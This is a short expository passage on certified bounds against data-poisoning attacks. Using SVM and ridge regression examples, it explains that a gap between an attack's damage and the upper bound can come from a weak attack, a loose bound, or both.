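A wide gap between an attack's damage and the upper bound means that the attack is weak, the bound is loose, or both. In the SVM example with three poisoned points, the best attack does no damage and the minimax bound is 0.9, so the entire gap comes from the bound. In the ridge example, gradient ascent from a bad start does damage of 0.80, while the worst case is 1.40. A certificate of 1.45 would leave a gap of 0.65, of which 0.60 would come from the attack. Someone who saw only the attack's damage and the bound in each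 example couldn't tell which of the two was responsible for the gap.

When the best known attack does less damage than the upper bound allows, the only way to learn whether the attack is weak or the bound is loose is to find a stronger attack or a tighter relaxation. Failing to find either is less informative, because several attacks that reach the same damage may share a weakness, and several relaxations may all ignore the same constraint.
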